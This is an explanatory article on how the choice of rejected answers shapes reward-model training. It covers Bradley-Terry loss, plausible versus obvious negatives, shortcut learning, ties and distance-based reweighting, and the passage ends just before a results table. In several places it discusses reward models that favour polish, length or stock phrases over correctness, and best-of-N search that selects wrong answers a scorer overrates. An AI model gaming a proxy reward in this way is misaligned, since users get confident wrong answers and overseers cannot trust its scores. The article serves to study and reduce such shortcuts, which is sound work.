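# Choosing wrong answers to train a reward model: plausible errors, obvious errors and the risk of learning a different task

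## How a reward model learns from rejected answers

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to steer language models, the systems behind chatbots, toward better answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy objective. The real objective is whatever people want from an answer, and Lambert points out that nobody can write a precise formula for it.

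People can usually tell which of two answers they like better, so developers collect comparisons. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Training adjusts the reward model until it scores the chosen responses above the rejected ones. Half of the responses in the training data are therefore rejected ones, also known as negatives. If these are all nonsense, the model may learn to recognise nonsense but not to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

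The scores have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. In one row of a worked example by Lambert, the scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first answer is selected. Developers can also train the language model further on the top-scoring answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

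Both uses favor answers that the scorer overrates. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a scorer to pick from increasing numbers of candidate solutions to school arithmetic problems. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly, which a wide enough search will find. The GPT-3 family models they used are long out of date, but choosing the highest-scoring answer still carries the same risk when the scorer is imperfect.

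### One pair, with numbers

A coat costs 80. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 20% tax. What is the final price?

The right answer is 72. A preference pair for this prompt might look like this:

- Chosen: "Taking 25% off 80 leaves 60. A 20% tax on 60 is 12. The final price is 72."
- Rejected: "Taking 25% off and adding 20% is a net change of −5%. 5% of 80 is 4. The final price is 76."

Write r(x, y) for the score that the model gives answer y on prompt x, with y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one. The standard method turns the two scores into a probability with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

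P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and larger margins push the probability toward 1. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Suppose that early in training the model gives the 72 answer a score of 0.4 and the 76 answer a score of 1.2. The margin is −0.8, so the probability that the 72 answer wins is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. Later the scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so the margin is 2.0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss has dropped to 0.13.

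Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures, so a score of 1.5 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network that produces the scores is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs one number. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on the data only once, because further passes cause overfitting.

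Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. They also argue that developers could do without the formula, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order and other training objectives can achieve that too.

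The loss depends on which answer was marked as chosen, not on whether that answer is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may favour a confident but wrong answer. A labeller in a hurry could easily choose the 76 solution over a messy calculation that arrived at 72.

### DPO, process reward models and verifiers

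Much of the research on rejected answers trained models that differ in some way from the one just described.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the one above, but replaces the score r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β is a constant. This quantity measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. On the coat pair, DPO would raise the probability of the 72 solution relative to that of the 76 solution. Researchers usually judge a DPO policy by the answers it writes, so if a set of negatives produces a better policy, that is only indirect evidence that the same set would produce a better reward model.

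A process reward model scores every step of a solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark steps in model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions. Their model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplies those probabilities to score the whole solution. If the three sentences of the 76 solution got 0.10, 0.95 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.09, and the 0.10 would identify the "net change" as the mistake. These labels are expensive, so they preferred to collect them on solutions that their current model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Solutions with obvious errors gave them less valuable feedback.

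A verifier estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Cobbe and colleagues built theirs by sampling 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, labelling each solution by its final answer alone, and training a second model to predict the label. Each solution has its own label, so the method needs no pairs. However, a solution with bad reasoning can be labelled correct, such as one that takes 10% off the coat for no reason and still gets 72. The field later called this kind of scorer an outcome reward model, though Lambert observes that authors use the term loosely. Some apply it to a model trained on pairs of a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one. Such a model is still an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and the coat pair is an example of its training data.

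The coat problem doesn't need a reward model, because a program can compare the final number with 72. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, relies on such checks. Lambert describes it as a separate stage alongside preference training, for domains where these checks exist. Reward models are useful for prompts whose answers a program can't check. The coat problem is still a good example because any reader can easily see which answers are wrong and why.

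### Four wrong answers to the coat question

The 76 solution is one of many responses that could fill the rejected slot. Here it is again with three others:

- The 76 solution: "Taking 25% off and adding 20% is a net change of −5%. 5% of 80 is 4. The final price is 76."
- The rant: "PERCENTAGES are a LIE invented by people who sell hats!!! Pay in buttons and RUN"
- The train answer: "The train covers 150 kilometres in 2 hours. Dividing 150 by 2 gives 75. The average speed is 75 kilometres per hour."
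- The garble: "80 25% =20 so 60 then tax 20 60.20 = total 6020 ??"

The four bad answers differ in ways that matter for training, and three properties are enough to tell them apart.

| Rejected answer | Is it wrong? | Does it look like a good answer? | Does it address the prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 76 solution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The rant | Yes | No | No |
| The train answer | Yes, for this prompt | Yes | No |
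| The garble | Yes | No | Yes |

Looks and relevance need separate columns because an answer can do well on one and badly on the other. The train answer is tidily written and its arithmetic is right, but it answers a different question. The garbled answer is about the coat and even reaches the correct 60, but it looks terrible.

All four are wrong, but in real data a rejected response can be correct. Suppose the rejected response were just "72" and the labeller passed it over because the chosen one showed its working. If the reward model is supposed to learn correctness, that pair contains a mislabelled negative, a rejected response that is correct or as good as the chosen one.

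Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used a similar scale of wrongness with school science questions. For "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, the wrong answers included "salt water" from the same question, "reduce the energy requirements" from a different question in the same test, and "is playing the piano" from an unrelated test. They trained one language-model adapter on right answers and another on wrong ones, then compared the likelihoods the two gave each option, without using a reward model. The most plausible wrong answers improved accuracy most, but even those from an unrelated test helped. However, the three kinds of wrong answer differ in both topic and form. "Is playing the piano" is off the subject and also has the wrong form for a question that asks for a substance, so the comparison does not establish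 which fault made it less useful.

The 76 solution is a plausible negative, meaning that it is well formed and on topic but wrong. Researchers more often call this a "hard negative" or a "near miss". Hamdan and Yuret trace "near miss" to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning. The rant, the train answer and the garble are cartoonish negatives, because a reader can tell that each is wrong without working out the price of the coat.

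"Easy" and "hard" have no fixed meaning across papers. *CWM* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether an agent's action is possible in a simulated science environment, counts actions from other tasks as hard negatives, such as heating water when the task is to cool it. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) says that random steps from other mathematics problems are often too easy because they are unrelated to the problem at hand. Both judgements seem reasonable, because the difficulty of an answer taken from another task depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Heating water is very close to cooling it, while a step about a train's speed has nothing to do with a problem about a coat.

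### Where rejected answers come from

Some rejected answers come from human comparisons. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Other developers sample answers from a model and keep the ones that fail a check. The third method is to create wrong answers deliberately. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples wrong answers where it can, and swaps an operator or flips a sign when the model keeps getting an easy problem right. On the coat problem, a flipped sign would turn the 25% discount into a 25% increase and the final price into 120. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds a benchmark from model mistakes, rule-based corruptions and small edits to good transcripts. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write convincing wrong solutions.

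### The fake task

A reward model can bring the loss on the pair with the 72 answer and the rant close to zero by scoring calm prose above capital letters. For the train answer, it only has to look for a price, and for the garble, it only has to look for complete sentences. None of these rules involves a percentage. Each one is a fake task, meaning a task other than the intended one that separates the training pairs equally well. Rules this crude do not work on the 76 solution.

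A fake task is based on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it. Many shortcuts are surface features, such as length, formatting, tone or a stock phrase, which a reader can see without judging content. The labels on such pairs may be accurate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses a public preference dataset from Skywork, notes that the surface cues it examines do predict the chosen response in that dataset. A model that relies on them therefore fits its training data well.

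In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that a small verifier could rank solutions from a much larger model well. They took this as indirect evidence, a hint that verifiers may rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" and do little thorough checking.

"Cartoonish" and "fake task" are plain descriptions. In the papers the same things go by the names "easy negatives" and "shortcut learning".

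## Why the difference between the two answers defines the task

The loss on a preference pair depends only on the reward margin, so anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. Suppose a reward model gives half a point to any answer that mentions a price. When it compares the 72 solution with the 76 solution, both get the half point and the margin doesn't change. When it compares the 72 solution with the train answer, only the 72 solution gets the half point, which widens the margin and lowers the loss. Training will therefore strengthen the price rule on the second pair but not on the first.

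This holds for every property an answer can have. If the rejected answers differ from the chosen ones in correctness, tone, length and subject, a model can reduce the loss by relying on any of the four.

### The score as a ratio

A result from statistics makes this exact. Take a pile of positive examples and an equally large pile of negative ones, and train a classifier to tell which pile an item came from. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the best possible estimate for an item u follows from Bayes' rule:

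P(positive | u) = p₊(u) / (p₊(u) + p₋(u)) = σ(log [p₊(u) / p₋(u)])

Here p₊(u) is the probability of u among the positives, p₋(u) is its probability among the negatives, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The ideal classifier's raw score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of p₊(u) to p₋(u).

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used this fact to fit probability models. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish observed data from artificial noise. Because they had generated the noise, they knew p₋ and could use the ratio to recover p₊, the data distribution they wanted to estimate. They showed that the estimates converge to the true values as the amount of data grows.

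The result carries over to preference pairs if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt are independent draws from their two piles. Given answers A and B, one from each pile, the probability that A is the chosen one is

σ(log [p₊(A) / p₋(A)] − log [p₊(B) / p₋(B)])

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log ratio in place of the score r. So an ideal reward model learns log(p₊/p₋), plus a constant for each prompt that has no effect on any margin. Gutmann and Hyvärinen could correct for their noise because they knew its distribution. Reward-model training has no such correction, so the distribution of the rejected answers stays in the score. The ideal model therefore changes if a developer replaces the rejected answers, even if every chosen answer stays the same.

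For example, suppose that 90% of the chosen answers are neatly written, and that a scorer's only input is whether an answer is neat. If the rejected answers are rants and 1% of them are neat, the ideal score for a neat answer is log(0.90/0.01), or about 4.5. If the rejected answers are plausible and 90% of them are neat, the ideal score is log(0.90/0.90), or zero.

The ratio is undefined for answers that never appear in the training data. If the labels are accurate and every rejected answer is a rant, the 76 solution is in neither the chosen nor the rejected set. Its ratio is zero divided by zero, so even the ideal classifier could give it any score. A real network's score will depend on which features of the other answers it learned to use.

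### A reward model with two weights

A toy reward model with two weights is enough to show how this happens:

r = w_c × correctness + w_s × polish

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Polish runs from 0 for a rant to 3 for neat, complete sentences. Polish stands in for the surface features that real reward models exploit. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy among them.

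The 72 solution scores 1 point higher than the rant on correctness and 3 points higher on polish, so a cartoonish pair has the differences (1, 3). The 72 solution scores 1 point higher than the 76 solution on correctness and the same on polish, so a plausible pair has the differences (1, 0).

Both weights start at zero. Each training step raises each weight by the pair's difference on that feature times a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The factor is the same for both weights, so training on cartoonish pairs keeps w_s at three times w_c. When w_c reaches 0.2, w_s is 0.6 and the margin is 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.0. The model then gives the 72 solution an 88% chance of beating the rant, and it ranks every training pair correctly.

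The scrappy but correct answer "60 after discount, 72 with tax" has a polish of 2. Compared with the 76 solution, it scores 1 higher on correctness and 1 lower on polish, so its margin is w_c − w_s = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the wrong answer gets the higher score. Further training on cartoonish pairs makes this worse, because w_c grows while w_s stays three times as large, so the margin, −2w_c, becomes more negative.

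In plausible pairs, both answers are equally polished, so training leaves the polish weight w_s unchanged and raises only the correctness weight w_c. The untidy correct answer then scores higher than the solution that gives 76, by the same margin as the neat correct answer does.

| Answer | Correctness | Polish | Score after cartoonish pairs (w_c = 0.2, w_s = 0.6) | Score after plausible pairs (w_c = 2, w_s = 0) |
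| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72 solution | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Scrappy right answer | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 76 solution | 0 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Rant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer can expose the fault only with pairs in which the correct answer isn't also the more polished one. Testing on held-out cartoonish pairs won't reveal it, because the answers in those pairs differ in the same ways as the answers in the training pairs, so the model gets 100% of them right. Collecting a million more such pairs would give the same result.

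### Mixing in plausible pairs

Suppose half the pairs are cartoonish and half are plausible. The average of (1, 3) and (1, 0) is (1, 1.5), so after the first step w_s is 1.5 times w_c, and the model still scores the 76 solution above the scrappy right answer.

The reward model improves with more training. The margin on the cartoonish pairs grows quickly because both weights contribute to it, so these pairs soon have little further effect. The plausible pairs still have small margins, and they raise only w_c. If the steps are small, w_c catches up with w_s when both are a little under 0.6, and from then on the scrappy right answer gets the higher score. w_s is about 1.0 when w_c reaches 2, and about 1.5 when w_c reaches 10.

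With noise-free labels, w_s never falls back to zero, because no pair in the mix pushes it down. It keeps growing, but so slowly that its ratio to w_c tends to zero. The ranking of answers depends on this ratio, so the plausible pairs correct the fault even though half of the data still rewards the shortcut.

However, the repair is slow, and late in training each extra unit of w_c takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before. Developers usually train a reward model on their data only once, as Lambert notes, so training of a real model could end while polish still has a lot of influence.

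### What the toy model leaves out

The result depends on the number 3. If polish ran from 0 to 1 instead, the cartoonish difference would be (1, 1), the two weights would grow together, and the scrappy right answer would get the higher score. So the example assumes that polish is a stronger signal inside the network than correctness is. This seems reasonable for the coat question, since capital letters are visible in any line of the rant, while someone has to do the percentages to find the error in the 76 solution. But it could be false for a network that is already good at arithmetic.

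A real network also has no input that represents correctness. It has to build one from what it learned in pretraining, and correctness in arithmetic may have little in common with correctness in history. Training on plausible errors pushes the network to build this feature, while training on obvious errors doesn't. But if the network can't work out which of two plausible answers is right, it may learn a subtler shortcut instead.

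Real labels contain mistakes. If labellers mislabel 10% of both kinds of pair, the best weights in the half-and-half mix are finite, at w_c = 2.2 and w_s = 0, so polish has no effect on the score. But labellers are likely to mistake a rant for the better answer less often than they mistake the 76 solution for it. With 1% errors on the cartoonish pairs and 30% on the plausible ones, the best weights are about w_c = 0.85 and w_s = 1.25. The 76 solution then scores higher than the scrappy right answer even after unlimited training. Adding more plausible pairs wouldn't help unless the labelling also improved.

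### Quality and artifact

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two answers determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one answer serves the prompt. The two answers alone determine an artifact A, such as length, bold type or an opening phrase like "Sure, here is the response:". S affects the preference label, and the open question is whether A does too.

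They proved that training data can't always settle this. Suppose the label depends on a weighted sum of S and A, and that A always changes in exact proportion to S. Then weight can move from one to the other without changing any prediction. The cartoonish pairs fit this case because their polish difference is always three times their correctness difference. The weights (2, 0), (0.2, 0.6) and (−1, 1) all give a margin of 2.0 on every such pair. All three models therefore have the same training loss, but the first ignores polish, while the third scores a wrong answer above an equally polished right one.

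The proof covers an extreme case, and in real data the correlation is looser. In the data that Liu and colleagues used, about 60% of the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones. A model that only counted words would do better than chance on this data but still get many pairs wrong, so the training loss puts some pressure on it to learn more than length.

To fix this, they borrowed the chosen and rejected answers of two other randomly picked prompts for each prompt, and made fourteen new comparisons. On the coat question, the 72 solution would beat each of the four borrowed answers. The 76 solution would also beat all four, because they assumed that a rejected answer is still an acceptable response to its own prompt. The six comparisons between two borrowed answers would count as ties. Half of the borrowed answers had been chosen for their own prompts, so they carry whatever artifacts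 chosen answers tend to have. Because they lose to both coat solutions, those artifacts become a less reliable guide to the label.

Liu and colleagues started from 700,000 preference pairs. To save computation, they checked a random half of the new comparisons and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predictions were clearly inaccurate. This left a total of 2.4 million training examples. Both of their models were pairwise ranking models built on Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google language model from 2024. Such a model reads the prompt and both answers together and predicts which answer is better, without scoring each separately.

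On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the results were:

| Category | Ordinary model | With borrowed answers and ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

They then used each reward model to label data for training a DPO policy. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, switching from the ordinary reward model to the repaired one raised the length-corrected win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened the average answer from 2,416 characters to 1,723. In another test, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers before training the reward models. When the reward models then picked the best of 8 or 64 responses, the ordinary model picked responses with that phrase more often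 than the repaired one did.

The gains on Chat Hard and Safety are large, but the repaired model also trained on more than three times as many examples, which may account for some of the gains. The ties contributed little. Without them, the policy's win rate was 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was slightly higher (8.44, against 8.31 with them).

The drop in reasoning is more relevant to the coat question. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect maths and code answers less, and that developers could instead score those answers against known ones. A simpler possible reason is that none of the fourteen new comparisons pairs a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, and the original pairs made up less than a third of the final data. The new comparisons mostly teach relevance. They may also encourage a different shortcut, because an answer that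 repeats words from the prompt will nearly always beat one borrowed from another prompt. Under the causal graph, this shortcut isn't an artifact, because it depends on the prompt.

### How much damage a shortcut does

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the general version of the two-weight example for DPO. Their policy has any number of causal features, which determine how good an answer is, and spurious features, which don't. They found that weight can reach the spurious features in two ways:

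- **Mean bias.** The chosen answers have more of the spurious feature on average, as in the cartoonish pairs. The very first training step follows this average.
- **Leakage.** The spurious feature has the same average in chosen and rejected answers, but its differences correlate with differences in real quality. Some of the weight that belongs to quality then goes to the spurious feature.

The second is harder to remove. Even if a developer balances a dataset so that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, length can still correlate with quality from pair to pair. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a method for cancelling the average style difference and states that the cancellation leaves this leakage in place.

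Under Moya and colleagues' theorem, either condition "generically" leads to a non-zero spurious weight, which allows for exceptions such as the half-and-half mix. With β set to 1, their equilibrium equation gives w_c = 2 and w_s = 0 for this mix, because the mean bias and the leakage happen to cancel. But the equation is an approximation for small margins, and a margin of 2 isn't small, which is why w_s keeps slowly increasing in the exact calculation above.

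They also separated two sources of error after deployment. One is having too little data, and this error disappears as the dataset grows. The other is a change in how the spurious features relate to quality, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this error. If that relation never changes, relying on the spurious features doesn't make a policy perform worse.

One experiment used DPO to train a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees made no difference to quality but correlated with it in the training data. On new pairs with the same correlation, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the correlation was weakened and to 64% when it was reversed. Testing only on pairs with the original correlation would not have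 revealed this problem.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found much less damage in a separate set of experiments, reported in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted shortcuts in either 10% or 90% of the training data and compared the results. They trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO, KTO and supervised fine-tuning. KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the chosen answers, without using the rejected ones. All the results are for policies, not reward models.

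In one maths dataset, the chosen solutions contained the words "the", "number" or "in" and the rejected ones did not. In another, every correct answer was between 1 and 5. Other datasets had questions about a passage, and the chosen answer always included a date or was always "no answer". The accuracies below are averages over the three model sizes.

| Planted shortcut | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% | KTO, 10% | KTO, 90% |
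| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths: certain words | 77.5% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 | 78.7% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 75.1% |
| Passage: dates | 31.1% | 30.2% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| Passage: always "no answer" | 30.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 20.0% |

Most of these changes are tiny, and some are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if shortcuts hurt accuracy. The largest drop in the study, from 46.5% to 10.8%, was for supervised fine-tuning on the "no answer" data. Since this method never uses the rejected answers, the drop must come from copying the chosen ones. Two other datasets, which required a special word at the end of every sentence, provide little evidence because accuracy on them was close to zero in most runs at both levels.

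These results are weak evidence that a reward model would avoid the same shortcuts. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether a policy's answers were right. A policy can learn to put the word "number" in every solution and still do the sums correctly, especially if it could do them before training. A reward model that learned to favor the word might score a wrong solution containing it above a right one without it, and best-of-N sampling would then select the wrong one.

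The pairs also differed in more than the planted shortcut. In one published maths example, the rejected solution does the arithmetic correctly but leaves out the final division by 20. This is a plausible negative, so the reward model learns something about correctness from the pair even though a shortcut is available. Unlike the hotel test, the evaluation did not systematically reverse the shortcut.

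### Ties as a repair

Plausible pairs reduce the influence of polish by raising the weight on correctness. Moya and colleagues instead lowered the weight on polish directly, using ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. For the coat question, a tie could be a neat solution and a messy one that both get 72. Which one is labelled "chosen" is random, because if it were always the neat one, the model would learn to reward neatness.

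In the two-weight model, such a tie has a correctness difference of zero and a polish difference of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Any weight on polish therefore moves the model's predictions away from 50% and raises the average loss on these ties. If a developer adds them to the cartoonish pairs, w_s still starts at three times w_c, but then shrinks toward zero as w_c grows. The plausible pairs had a weaker effect, only slowing the growth of w_s.

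On the hotel task, making ties 70% of the training data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% and left ordinary accuracy at 92%. Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on data in which a random nonlinear function had mixed the causal and spurious features. Ties raised its accuracy under the reversed correlation from about 25% to about 70%, so the effect doesn't require the features to be separate, as they are in the two-weight model.

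Ties take up a lot of training, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, looked for a way to get the same benefit from fewer of them. Their starting point was that a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. The useful ties are those where the model scores one of two equally good answers far above the other.

They derived two ways of choosing ties. The more exact one estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. It needs the gradient of each tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model. The second method needs less computation. It trains a model on the ordinary pairs, uses it to score every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. A new model then trains on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties. They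 proved that the second method is the best one that uses only the margins, if the spurious differences follow a particular Gaussian distribution and the ties have only a small total weight in training.

In a simulation with a log-linear policy, 100 ties chosen by margin helped as much as about 300 chosen at random. With a small neural reward model, 500 ties chosen by margin did about 7.5 percentage points better than 500 chosen at random, and also better than 1,500 chosen at random.

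They also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on two tasks. One was a version of the hotel task. The other paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, and the safe answer was always the better of the two. They inserted emojis so that the safe answer usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. To make a tie, they paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis.

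| Task (correlation reversed in the test) | 500 random ties | 500 ties chosen by margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The approximate rule did about as well as the exact one on the hotel task and better on the emoji task. The emoji task is closer to real preference data, because the answers are ordinary text and the model itself has to recognise which ones are unsafe. The gain was about half as large on the emoji task as on the hotel task, and even with the selected ties the model was wrong on nearly a third of the emoji pairs.

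In all these experiments the researchers knew what the shortcut was, because they had put it there. They could make ties by deleting emojis or swapping the fields in a hotel's profile. With real data, someone has to decide that two answers are equally good. In the comments on a LessWrong post about the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, one reader pointed out that nobody can measure true quality, only how good an answer looks after a careful check. The person who replied agreed that ties can reduce a model's reliance on how an answer looks at a glance, but can't make the model judge quality better than the careful check does. A labeller who checks only that the working is complete would call the 72 and 76 solutions a tie, and training on that tie would reduce the model's weight on correctness.

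## How training divides its effort between easy and hard pairs

Besides adding ties or plausible pairs to the training data, a developer can change how much each existing pair counts. Pairs already count unequally under the ordinary loss. The developer can measure the difference using the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that a pair makes to the model's weights.

### The gradient of one pair

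Write d for the reward margin, so that the loss is −log σ(d). The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), and the chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the model's weights:

gradient = −(1 − σ(d)) × ∇(r_c − r_r)

Here r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and ∇(r_c − r_r) is the rate at which their difference changes as the weights change.

The term 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, the probability the model gives to the wrong ranking. When the model gave the 72 solution a 31% chance of beating the 76 solution, its prediction error was 0.69.

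The other term is easiest to work out for the last layer, which computes the score as r = w · h + b. Here h is the answer's representation, a list of numbers that the rest of the network computes from the prompt and the answer, while w and b are weights. The constant b cancels, and the size of the gradient for w is

(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_c − h_r‖

‖h_c − h_r‖ is the distance between the two representations. Multiplying the error by this distance gives how strongly the pair changes the last layer.

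### Error against distance

The prediction error falls quickly once the model ranks a pair correctly:

| Reward margin | Prediction error |
| --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "a form of implicit hard-example mining". If error alone determined how much a pair influenced training, pairs with an obviously wrong answer would do little harm, because they would stop affecting the model soon after it learned to rank them.

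Distance, by contrast, gives easy pairs more pull. The 72 solution and the rant have almost nothing in common, while the 72 and 76 solutions share a subject, a tone and many of their words. Suppose the distance is 10 for the cartoonish pair and 1 for the plausible one. If the model already ranks the cartoonish pair correctly with a margin of 2, that pair's pull is 0.119 × 10 = 1.19. If the model is undecided on the plausible pair, that pair's pull is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The cartoonish pair therefore has more than twice the pull of the plausible one, even though the model already ranks it correctly.

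Even a badly wrong ranking of the plausible pair wouldn't reverse this, because the prediction error can't exceed 1, so a pair at distance 1 can't have a pull above 1. The cartoonish pair's pull drops below 0.5 only when its margin passes 2.9.

### When cartoonish pairs steer training and when they waste it

Suppose a batch has 90 cartoonish pairs and 10 plausible ones, with the same distances as before, and the pulls within each group point in the same direction. At the start every margin is zero, so the cartoonish pairs have a total pull of 450 and the plausible pairs a total of 5. The cartoonish pairs therefore determine most of the update at this stage, and the model learns whatever separates calm prose from rants.

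Suppose the model stays undecided on the plausible pairs. When the cartoonish margins reach 4, the totals are 16 for the cartoonish pairs and 5 for the plausible ones. The totals are equal at a margin of about 5.2. Beyond that, the cartoonish pairs still take up 90% of the computation but barely change the model.

Pairs with cartoonishly wrong answers may steer training only briefly, because their margins grow quickly. When a pair updates the last layer, its own margin grows in proportion to its prediction error times the square of the distance between its two answers' features. At the same prediction error, a pair at distance 10 gains margin 100 times as fast as a pair at distance 1. But by the time the cartoonish pairs stop having much influence, the model already relies on the features that separate their answers.

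Labelling mistakes can make the steering last longer. If a labeller accidentally marks the rant as the chosen answer, and the model correctly prefers the 72 solution by 4 points, the prediction error is 0.98 and the pull is 9.8. This pull is in the wrong direction and about 20 times that of the undecided plausible pair.

### Measurements on real reward models

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, tested whether distance has this effect in practice. The formula for the pull is exact for the last layer. For the rest of the network, they derived an upper bound by assuming that a change in the weights has similar effects on two answers with similar representations. To check how well distance tracks the size of the full term ∇(r_c − r_r), they measured the correlation between the two. It was 0.93 for a model built on Gemma-2b-it. For one built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,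 it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

They then grouped pairs with nearly the same margin, and therefore nearly the same prediction error. Within each group, the gradient grew steadily with distance.

Of the four RewardBench categories, Reasoning had the smallest average gradient and the smallest distances between paired answers, while the answers in Safety and Chat pairs were much further apart. In a typical Safety pair, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. Many Reasoning pairs consist of two nearly identical programs. In one example, the task is to find the largest prime factor of a number n. The correct program checks whether each candidate factor j is prime, but the wrong one checks n itself, so it always returns 1. The programs differ by a single letter, and the ordinary reward model scored the wrong one higher.

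### NormBT

To remove the effect of distance, Xie and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε)

μ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method is called NormBT. With μ = 5.5, the cartoonish pair at distance 10 gets a weight of 0.55 and the plausible pair at distance 1 gets 5.5. Their pulls become 0.66 and 2.75, so the plausible pair now has about four times the effect of the cartoonish one. The training code treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the model could lower the loss just by moving the two representations apart.

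In the two-weight example with equal numbers of cartoonish and plausible pairs, the polish weight after the first step is 1.5 times the correctness weight. Dividing by distance reduces this to 0.72 times, which is enough to rank the scrappy right answer above the 76 solution.

Xie and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two small language models from 2024, on two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. One set was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, a large collection that combines several public datasets, and the other was a curated Skywork dataset. The table lists RewardBench accuracy for the ordinary loss and then for NormBT.

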